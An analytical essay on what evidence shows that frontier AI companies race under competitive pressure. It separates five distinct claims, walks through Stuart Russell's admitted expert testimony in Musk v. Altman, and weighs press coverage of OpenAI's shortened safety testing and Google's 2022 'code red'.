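# What Counts as Evidence That AI Companies Are Under Competitive Pressure to Move Fast

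## What exactly is being claimed when someone says AI companies are racing?

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). Their leaders have said publicly that they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

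Researchers, journalists and AI companies' own staff often describe the companies as racing one another, with strong incentives to advance quickly despite the risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered such an opinion as an expert witness in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), and the court had to decide whether a jury could hear it.

The statement is short, but it usually carries several claims at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, moves within a few lines from the advantages of speed to the pressure on companies, then to shortened safety tests, and finally to a trap in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer. All of that may be true. Still, a document that supports one step can have no bearing on the next, so it helps to separate five claims:

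1. Moving first pays.
2. The people who run the companies feel pressure to move fast.
3. The pressure makes the companies faster than they would be without close rivals.
4. The pressure reduces the companies' safety effort.
5. No company can slow down alone.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, though people often argue as if each implied the next. An invented company, Halden, illustrates this.

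### From reward to pressure to speed

An incentive is a feature of the situation that rewards a choice, whether or not anyone feels it or acts on it. People disagree about how much the AI market rewards being first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the strong view that network effects (a product becomes more valuable as more people use it), data and concentrated talent give the first mover "enormous" advantages, and that the first company to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market. On this view, speeding up is plausibly a company's best choice whatever its rivals do. If they hold back, it takes the market, and if they speed up too, it has to keep pace to survive.

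Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, dispute that AI companies are in a race. They see few network effects in AI products. Users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience, and the companies trade places on the leaderboards month by month. They grant that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will emerge. This is a good objection to the idea that one company will capture the whole market, but a weaker one to the claim that companies benefit from moving fast. Easy switching makes a lead less valuable in the long run, but it also means that a company that falls behind can lose its customers within weeks.

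Suppose customers do go to whoever releases first. A patient donor funds Halden, and its founders never look at sales figures and assume the market will wait for them. The incentive exists, but nobody at Halden feels it. They lack felt pressure, which is a decision-maker's own belief that slowing down would hurt the company. Founders can also be terrified of losing a prize that no company could in fact win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that what matters for competitive dynamics is that key decision-makers appear sincere in thinking the rewards are there. Because incentives and beliefs can differ, an economist's study of the AI market cannot settle what the people in charge feel, nor can a chief executive's frightened memo settle how the market works.

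Suppose Halden now gets a new chief executive, who reads about rivals every morning and believes that any delay would ruin the company. Halden may be no faster as a result. It may already run every chip it can buy, so the worry adds nothing to its output. Or its customers may pay far more for a better model than for the current one, so Halden would hurry to build it even without rivals. People in the industry also have other reasons for haste. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, though he says this while arguing for a slower pace (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

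The third claim is therefore about the difference between a company's observed pace and its counterfactual pace, which is how fast it would have moved without close rivals. Nobody observes the counterfactual pace, so researchers have to estimate or model it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which racing companies finish in 18 months a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. When the third claim holds across an industry, with each developer speeding up because it expects rivals to get ahead, the pattern is usually called race dynamics.

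Competition could speed companies up or slow them down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites economic research on an inverted-U relationship, in which competition stimulates innovation under some conditions and weakens it under others. One reason competition can weaken innovation is that a company has less to gain from paying for a discovery if it expects rivals to copy it within months. AI companies copy one another quickly, so competition may discourage some kinds of research, though the companies' heavy spending suggests that this effect does not dominate.

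### Safety, and slowing down alone

Competition could clearly make Halden faster without reducing its safety effort. Halden might respond to rivals by hiring a second team of engineers and renting more chips, while keeping the same safety staff and the same eight weeks of testing before each release. If it sells mainly to hospitals, which would cancel their contracts after one bad failure, competition might even push it to extend testing to ten weeks.

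*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how expectations about competitors can encourage earlier deployment and less evaluation, but denies that competition invariably reduces safety. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result, so anyone who claims that competition is reducing safety in a particular setting needs evidence from that setting. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* divides the question by type of harm, which seems more useful than a single answer. For many types of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on safety, because fixing the problem gives them an advantage over competitors. But the paper argues that frontier companies are neglecting research into possible catastrophes. The fourth claim could therefore be true of the most important dangers even if it is false of the errors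 that customers notice.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. The same passage says that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". A chief executive has an obvious interest in saying that his company improves others' behavior. Self-interest explains the admission about a race to the bottom less easily, although it also helps the essay's later case for legislation. Fortune (2026) saw both pressures after OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer: the two appeared to compete over which cared more about safety, while trying not to slow so much that customers left for a more capable product.

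"Safety effort" is also ambiguous, because it can mean money, staff or time. If Halden doubled its safety team and halved its testing period in the same month, people could accurately report either an increase or a decrease in its safety effort.

Suppose Halden does cut its testing from eight weeks to three because a rival has announced a launch. The fourth claim then holds for Halden. But the company has two years of cash and customers on long contracts. It could restore the eight weeks even if its rivals didn't slow down, and would lose only a few sales, but it prefers not to.

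The fifth claim, which people inside the industry tend to press, is that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a consensus among industry insiders that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, without asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process in return. This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because Sacks was addressing two leading companies together, and a prisoner's dilemma allows for both slowing down together.

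Much depends on what "cannot" means:

- If it means that a company is unable to slow at all, the claim is false. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its work. "But neither is stopping," as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) put it.
- If it means that slowing costs a company customers or position, the claim is a matter of degree, and the evidence has to show how large the cost is.
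- If it means that one company's restraint does little for the world, the claim can be true of a company that could easily afford to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*”, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. That would be so however much cash Anthropic had in the bank.

Amodei similarly sorts the proposals in his September essay by who would have to take part. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, limits on the rate of progress would need the whole industry, and a third step would need other governments.

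### Companies and countries

The rivals in an AI race are sometimes companies and sometimes the United States and China, and many statements don't distinguish between the two races. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes one barely controlled race among a handful of companies from another between two superpowers.

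OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors, while the American and Chinese governments compete for military and economic power. Evidence of one kind of competition is not necessarily evidence of the other. Vice President Vance's warning that an American pause could leave the country at the mercy of Chinese AI is evidence of how the administration sees China, but not that OpenAI brought a release forward because of Google. Likewise, a leaked message about Google's launch date would not show whether the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. An American company can lose customers to a cheap Chinese model, but that is still competition between companies.

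The two rivalries also differ in how far apart the competitors are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its place among American companies but leave most of the American lead over China intact.

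The national contest may not be a race at all. Arbel and Tokson argue that it has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but countries keep adding to their military AI capabilities, and a lead does not last because knowledge leaks. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept quiet about the method when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

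The one serious candidate for a finishing line is AGI, which could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race needs a goal (they remark that there is no "GDP race"), but they doubt that AGI would give its owner such an advantage. They also argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. Arbel and Tokson consider whether AI that improves itself would turn a small lead into a permanent one. They answer that returns usually diminish, and that the need for chips, factories and electricity would slow the leader down. Someone who expects much faster self-improvement than they do will still think there is a finishing line.

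None of this applies to the companies. Supermarkets compete every week without a finish line, and the five claims require only that a company has close rivals and would lose something by falling behind. Arbel and Tokson themselves expect normal competitive pressures to continue if governments drop the language of a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage claiming that the race to AGI is in practice among mainly American companies, and that the story of a race with China began largely as a fiction.

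### What makes something evidence

Arbel and Tokson suspect that race talk may put real pressure on the companies, or may give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. The two possibilities produce the same public statements, which is why the number of such statements is a poor guide. The likelihood ratio makes the point exact. It measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

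$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 provides little evidence either way.

Take the statement "we are in a race with China, and we cannot afford to slow down". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the AI industry using this story to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation, with sincere believers and people chasing government contracts telling it alike. Imagine that 90 of every 100 companies that feel pressure would make the statement, and that 85 of every 100 that feel none would make it too. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. The statement may be perfectly sincere, but hearing it should hardly move anyone. Now imagine a private message in which a manager cancels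 a safety test because a rival launches on Tuesday. If 20 in 100 companies under pressure would produce such a message at some point, against 2 in 100 of the others, the ratio is 10. (The figures are invented, and ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply only when the pieces are independent.)

A ratio applies to a particular claim. The manager's message is strong evidence of felt pressure and of reduced safety effort, at least in that one case, but it is weak evidence about whether the company could have waited without serious harm to its business. The ratio also depends on what would happen if the claim were false. If a company releases a new model every two months, and would keep the same schedule just because customers pay for better models, the schedule has a ratio of 1 for the claim that rivals set its pace, however frequent the releases are.

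## How did a court judge an expert who made this claim?

In an American jury trial, the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decides how much of it to believe. In March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, had to decide whether jurors could hear Stuart Russell's opinion about AI companies' incentives.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a day-by-day log of the trial. He left the board in 2018, launched a for-profit rival, xAI, in 2023, and sued in 2024. Musk accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust (a duty to use donations for the donor's charitable purpose) and of unjustly enriching themselves as OpenAI turned commercial. He also accused Microsoft, an investor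 in OpenAI, of aiding the breach.

Musk's lawyers had a reason to want an AI scientist to testify. OpenAI's stated mission was to develop AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. If jurors accept that commercial incentives push companies toward AGI regardless of the dangers, they may find it easier to believe that going commercial betrayed that mission.

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

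1. AI is a powerful technology that will transform society.
2. It carries substantial risks unless people invest in understanding and controlling it.
3. Companies that develop AI, and governments too, have "very strong incentives" to pursue AGI "despite the safety risks".
4. The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

OpenAI asked the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony, arguing that his opinions were irrelevant. She answered that Russell could help the jury even though he had not assessed OpenAI's specific safety practices. She also found that his opinions were not unfairly prejudicial, since Musk had a for-profit AI company too. Presumably anything Russell said about incentives would reflect on Musk's company, xAI, as much as on OpenAI.

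OpenAI's lawyers objected separately to the third opinion, calling it "based on nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an "anonymous news article". The judge found this unpersuasive and gave her reasons in two sentences and a citation. She pointed to Russell's experience in the field, including his policy work on AI safety and his part in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She cited *Fortune Dynamic v. Victoria's Secret* (2010), an appeals decision in which an expert's forty years of work in an industry were a sufficient basis to testify. She added that Russell's report cited massive private investment in AI. She did not respond to the point about the news article, and her order does not identify the article.

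### What the rules ask of an expert

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The expert's opinion must also help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets these conditions. The committee that drafted the amendment thought too many judges were admitting poorly supported opinions and leaving juries to evaluate them.

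Judges apply the rule in light of three Supreme Court decisions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. It suggested asking whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. These questions work well for a chemical study, but they are hard to apply to an opinion that companies have strong incentives, because such an opinion has no error rate.

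*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is closer to OpenAI's complaint. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in electrical equipment, and his experts relied partly on a study of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or say-so (literally "he himself said it"). A judge may decide that the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

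*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tire that blew out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert, an engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin, looked at the tire, felt it, and concluded that a defect had caused the failure. The Supreme Court held that judges must screen experts who rely on practical experience as well as those who rely on science, and it accepted that extensive experience can support a conclusion. People often cite the case for that last point, but the Court also upheld the exclusion of this expert's testimony. It did not doubt his knowledge of tires, but it found that nobody had shown that his way of inspecting this tire could reveal why it had failed.

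An official committee note from 2000 made this a requirement for experts like Russell. A witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is enough to support that conclusion, and how it applies to the facts.

Rule 703 lets experts rely on material the jury could not see, as long as others in their field would reasonably rely on the same kind of material. A doctor, for example, can base an opinion partly on a nurse's notes even if the nurse never testifies. So relying on the news article did not automatically make Russell's opinion inadmissible. Whether an expert on corporate incentives would reasonably rely on an anonymous article is a harder question, and the order does not analyze it under Rule 703.

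### How much the third opinion claimed

Russell's third opinion fits the first of the five claims, that companies benefit from moving first, but its wording falls slightly short of supporting even that. It describes an incentive to pursue AGI, which is not necessarily an incentive to build it before anyone else. A company with no rivals could have very strong reasons to build something so valuable and still take its time.

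The opinion contains none of the other four claims. It doesn't cover whether executives feel pressure, whether rivals make them move faster, or whether one company could slow down alone. A company can pursue a dangerous technology and spend heavily on making it safe, so the phrase about pursuing AGI "despite the safety risks" is different from the fourth claim, that competition reduces safety effort, though it may sound similar.

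The private investment fits the opinion reasonably well, since people who put enormous sums into AI companies presumably expect AI to pay. But they would invest just as eagerly in an industry where several companies could profit and arriving first hardly mattered. The investment is therefore only weak evidence that being *first* pays, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The judge also cited it only to support the claim about companies. She gave no basis except Russell's experience for the half of the opinion about governments.

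### Does a career in AI research make someone an expert on corporate incentives?

OpenAI had a respectable argument that Russell's career in AI did not qualify him to give this opinion. His field is computer science, and questions about how a market treats the company that comes second, or what a board does when a rival announces a launch, are for economists and people who have run companies. The comparison with *Fortune Dynamic* is loose too, because that expert had spent forty years working in an industry, while the order describes Russell as a professor who has studied and published on AI. Helping to found a safety association shows that he is committed to a cause, but it doesn't show that he knows how companies make decisions. The order also contains no explanation of how a long career in AI leads to this conclusion, although the committee note calls for one. Finally, jurors hardly need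 expert testimony to understand that people invest in things they expect to make money from.

One argument for letting Russell testify is that the incentives depend on technical questions. The value of AGI to a company depends on what AGI could do. The value of getting there first depends on whether an early lead would grow, for example because AI speeds up AI research, and on how quickly rivals could copy it. An economist would have to ask someone like Russell about these questions. A person who has spent decades in a field also gets to know the people in it, and Russell has spoken publicly of private conversations with AI executives, though the order does not mention them. OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine him and call their own expert.

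It was also awkward for OpenAI to call the opinion baseless. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the Midas Project, a civil society group that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the company itself warns in its charter that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without enough safety precautions. This suggests that others shared Russell's concern, but it doesn't make him an economist, and a court still has to ask whether he has a proper basis for his opinion.

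The ruling looks right for an opinion this modest, although the stated reasons are thin. Russell can use his technical knowledge to reason from what AGI would be able to do to the conclusion that the rewards for building it are very large, and the investment figures support that conclusion. His technical knowledge would not support much more. If Musk's lawyers had asked him to testify that OpenAI cut a particular round of safety tests because Google was about to launch, *Kumho Tire* would have been a serious obstacle, since Russell would have been explaining a specific decision he had not examined.

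### What the same order kept out

Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's fourth opinion because its support was inadequate, though the opinion itself was the more cautious of the two. Hardly anyone would deny that a powerful technology *could* become catastrophic if people neglected its dangers. Russell's report cited probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, and OpenAI objected that these came from unsourced hearsay he had not analyzed himself. At a pretrial conference, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own opinion.

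The judge gave two grounds. First, an expert cannot be a mere "conduit or transmitter" for what other people have said outside court. Second, insofar as the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed what it could prove, and Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude even relevant evidence for that reason. The second ground is easy to understand, because a juror who hears a percentage for human extinction will probably remember it when deciding whether Altman broke a promise to Musk.

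Both opinions drew on other people's writing, so that can't explain why the court treated them differently. Russell held the third opinion himself and could defend it under questioning, but he could not have defended numbers he did not endorse. If he had given his own estimate and explained his reasoning, he would have met the first objection, though perhaps not the one about prejudice.

The hearsay rule also limited what the jury could learn from the press. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true, and courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. For example, a news story might report that a rival of Halden, the invented company, will launch on Tuesday. The story is hearsay if it is offered to prove that the rival was going to launch, but not if it is offered to prove that Halden's chief executive read it and felt rushed,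 because it could have that effect even if it were false.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the rule to three items:

- **A *Wall Street Journal* article** of March 2025 about Altman's removal and return as chief executive. Musk's lawyers wanted to use deposition testimony (sworn answers given before trial) in which Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, responded to passages from it. None of the trial witnesses had written the article, so the judge excluded that testimony and refused to let the article in by "a backdoor".
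- **An *Economist* article** of May 2024 about AI regulation, by McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner. The judge allowed testimony about this one, since the lawyers had been asking the two women about their own words.
- **Social media posts** of 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The judge excluded them as hearsay.

The order does not name the executive, but on that date Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, posted publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Musk's lawyers said they wanted the posts to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn any sooner, not to prove that their contents were true. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk had already told the court he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had turned commercial, and hired lawyers that year to look into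 it.

A reader outside the courtroom should not treat these rulings as a ranking of the evidence. Posts by someone who worked at OpenAI probably reveal more about its safety effort than a general opinion from a professor who had not studied its practices. The jury could hear the professor because he would be there to answer questions. Readers can't cross-examine anyone, but unlike a jury they can read the posts, compare them with other accounts, and consider the author's motives.

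### What the jury heard

On 4 May 2026, Russell told the court, "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," and said that its lead over everyone else would keep growing (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, Associated Press). This testimony makes the first of the five claims almost explicitly. It goes further than the written opinion because it is about being first. It is also more open to dispute. Arbel and Tokson, who criticize race talk, doubt that any lead in AI lasts.

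Russell also described a "winner take all" struggle that itself threatens humanity, and he listed harms ranging from discrimination to job losses. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge had already barred discussion of existential threats from AI and told the lawyers that the trial was not about the technology's safety risks.

eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that Russell was the only expert Musk's lawyers called to address AI technology directly. He was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies or go through its corporate documents in detail, so Musk's side still had to connect the general pressure he described to specific decisions at OpenAI. Anyone who uses an expert's view of the industry to criticize one company has to make the same connection.

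Russell disclosed a fee of $5,000 an hour, about $250,000 in all, which Wang reports was roughly 20% of his annual earnings. The fee is a fair reason for caution, but it probably doesn't explain his opinion, since in March 2023, before Musk sued, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. A bigger problem with treating the testimony as evidence is that lawyers look for witnesses whose known views help their client. Musk's team could almost certainly have found some distinguished AI researcher to say that the incentives are strong, whether or not most researchers agree, so the fact that one testified is almost no evidence for the claim. The reasons Russell gave still count as much as they would outside court.

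Other witnesses came closer to the claims Russell had not addressed, but most of them had something at stake. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 of its people worked on safety. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, recalled a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk, who was leaving, seemed to want to "race towards AGI" for fear that someone else would get it first and do the wrong thing with it. If Achiam remembers correctly, this is evidence only that Musk felt pressure, years before the present market existed. KTVU also reported that Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million.

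OpenAI's own lawyers argued at trial that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). This fits Russell's opinion but supports it less than it first appears to. The lawyers had a strong motive to make the argument, because it gave OpenAI an innocent reason for turning commercial. A company can also need money to keep up with Google and still test every model carefully.

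### What nobody decided

The jury didn't reach any of this, because it answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk announced an appeal.

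So no one in the case ruled on whether AI companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI. A victory for Musk would not have settled that question either. The jurors had to decide whether the defendants had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, and they could have found for Musk on both questions even if they rejected all of Russell's testimony.

When Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted the expert's opinion in her March order, she decided only that its basis was good enough for a jury to consider, not that it was correct. In the same order, she admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed between 50% and 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI and Microsoft complained that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. She wrote that the issue was "not whether the Court agrees" with him, and that cherry-picking bears on how much weight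 the testimony deserves. Judges can also admit experts from opposing sides who contradict each other.

A federal judge considered Russell's experience, together with evidence of massive private investment, enough to let a jury hear testimony that AI companies have very strong incentives to pursue AGI. The judge did not find that the companies were racing or that OpenAI had cut back on safety because of its rivals.

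## How much can press coverage show?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept a *Wall Street Journal* article out of *Musk v. Altman* as hearsay. Outside court, people have little choice but to use such articles, because much of what the public knows about decisions inside AI companies first appeared in the press. How much an article proves depends mainly on where the reporter got the information.

A named interview shows what an executive was willing to say in public. It is stronger evidence when the statement could harm the executive or the company than when the company would have put it in a press release anyway. A leaked document is often better, since people tell colleagues things they would never tell a journalist, although a chief executive who writes to thousands of employees must expect the message to leak. Anonymous sources can describe things that no spokesperson would admit. But readers can't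 tell what a source was in a position to know, or whether the source had a grudge, so they have to trust the newspaper to have checked. Commentary usually contains no new facts and is useful mainly when the commentator notices another explanation for the known ones.

### Did OpenAI cut its safety testing?

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), Jikguard's copy of an article from the technology site ZDNET. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testing time fell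 from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One tester called the change "reckless", a word that City AM used in its headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Eight sources are a lot for a story like this, so it probably doesn't rest on one person's lie or faulty memory. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem was. If all eight worked on the same rushed test, they could be right about o3 without knowing whether OpenAI rushed its other tests. A reporter who asks around for complaints will also hear mostly from people who have them. Still, the central allegation is about how long the tests lasted, which testers are well placed to know.

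OpenAI replied twice. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, a reply that TipRanks quoted in part. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025) covered that update in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* on 16 April, five days after the Financial Times story, but a new policy gives little information about how long testers had before it. OpenAI did not deny the story in either reply. If it had still been giving testers months, a spokesperson could easily have said so, so the replies slightly strengthen the story.

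Better support came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR wrote, under its own name, that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to get early access to models, so the statement was awkward to publish, which makes it easier to believe. The statement may not be fully independent of the anonymous account, because METR's staff could have been among the eight sources.

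The story is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI cut the time for testing at least one important model. It is weaker evidence for the fourth of the five claims, that competition *caused* a cut in safety effort. A tester sees the deadline but may not know why managers chose it. Managers might want an early release because of rivals, or because customers would pay for the new model at once. Better automated tests could shorten an evaluation without making it less thorough, though ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) reports that the sources described the testing as less thorough. The story is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI could have waited without serious harm to its business.

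### Ten articles from one leak

At least ten other outlets retold the Financial Times story. A reader who searched for evidence that OpenAI had cut its testing would have found many matching reports, nearly all based on accounts from the same eight people.

The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Suppose the original report has a ratio of 4 for the claim that OpenAI cut its testing (an invented figure). Ten independent reports of that strength would multiply to $4^{10}$, which is more than a million, enough to convince almost anyone. For a report $F$ and a set of retellings $R$, the correct calculation for a claim $C$ is:

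$$\frac{P(F,R \mid C)}{P(F,R \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F, C)}{P(R \mid F, \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction is the probability of the retellings if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false, given that the Financial Times has published. Other outlets would have repeated the story in either case, because their writers relied on the newspaper and did not check with OpenAI's testers. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and the total stays close to 4. The fraction might be slightly above 1, since an editor with good contacts at OpenAI could have dropped a story those contacts knew to be wrong.

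Retelling can also make a story less accurate. TipRanks attributed the haste to competition with American giants such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, while The Decoder's list of rivals also included Musk's xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasized China's DeepSeek. City AM wrote of a "global AI arms race", which turns a story about a company's release schedule into one about nations. These differences mostly reflect the writers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence of which rivals OpenAI feared.

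Most of the retellings credit the Financial Times in their first few lines, but some are harder to trace. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) opens with what the eight people "revealed", as if they had spoken to TechBriefly, and the site ran the story again two days later. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* cites "multiple sources familiar with the process". The easiest way to find the origin is to search for an odd detail, such as the number eight or the phrase "just days", and sort the results by date. The original is usually the earliest article whose reporters say they spoke to someone or saw a document themselves. If a later article contains something new, it is worth checking whether its writer spoke to anyone or just added an interpretation.

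Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* says the Financial Times story seems to corroborate Jan Leike's complaint, when he left OpenAI in 2024, that safety had taken a back seat to products. There is a better case for counting these as two sources, because Leike had left almost a year before the story and was describing what he had seen himself. But he complained about the company's priorities in general, while the eight testers complained about deadlines, so their accounts support each other only loosely.

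### Google's code red

In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the month before, had led "Google's management" to declare a "code red". They cited a memo and an audio recording for their report that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. They also quoted an unnamed executive who called the effort make or break for the company. But they gave no source for the phrase "code red", which became the most famous part of the story.

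Coverage soon became more dramatic. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) described the code red as panic. A *New York Times* follow-up the following January, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, said Pichai himself had declared the code red. Its reporters had seen a slide presentation and spoken to two people about Google's plans, according to an extract on Slashdot.

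In March, Pichai told the podcast Hard Fork, in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), "I did not issue a code red," but acknowledged that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) then returned to attributing the code red to "someone in management". Despite this correction, the headline of Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, still credited Pichai with declaring a code red in 2022 more than two years later.

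Who used the phrase hardly matters for the second claim, that Google's leaders felt pressure. In the same interview, Pichai said he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency". Fortune (2023) reported that Insider had obtained audio of a Google meeting at which Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business, answered critics who said the company had missed its chance in AI. The memo, Kurian's remarks and Pichai's statement did not all come from one leak, and together they make it hard to doubt that Google's leaders felt threatened.

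It is less clear whether the pressure made Google faster. Google moved staff from research and other departments to AI products, and it released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. In a rare on-the-record statement about what Google would have done otherwise, Pichai later said that "in a different world" it would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted by Goldman). He could mean a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in which case Bard came out roughly when it would have anyway, or a few months after Bard's own release, in which case OpenAI sped Google up by that much. He was also explaining why Google had come second, which gave him a reason to make the company sound careful.

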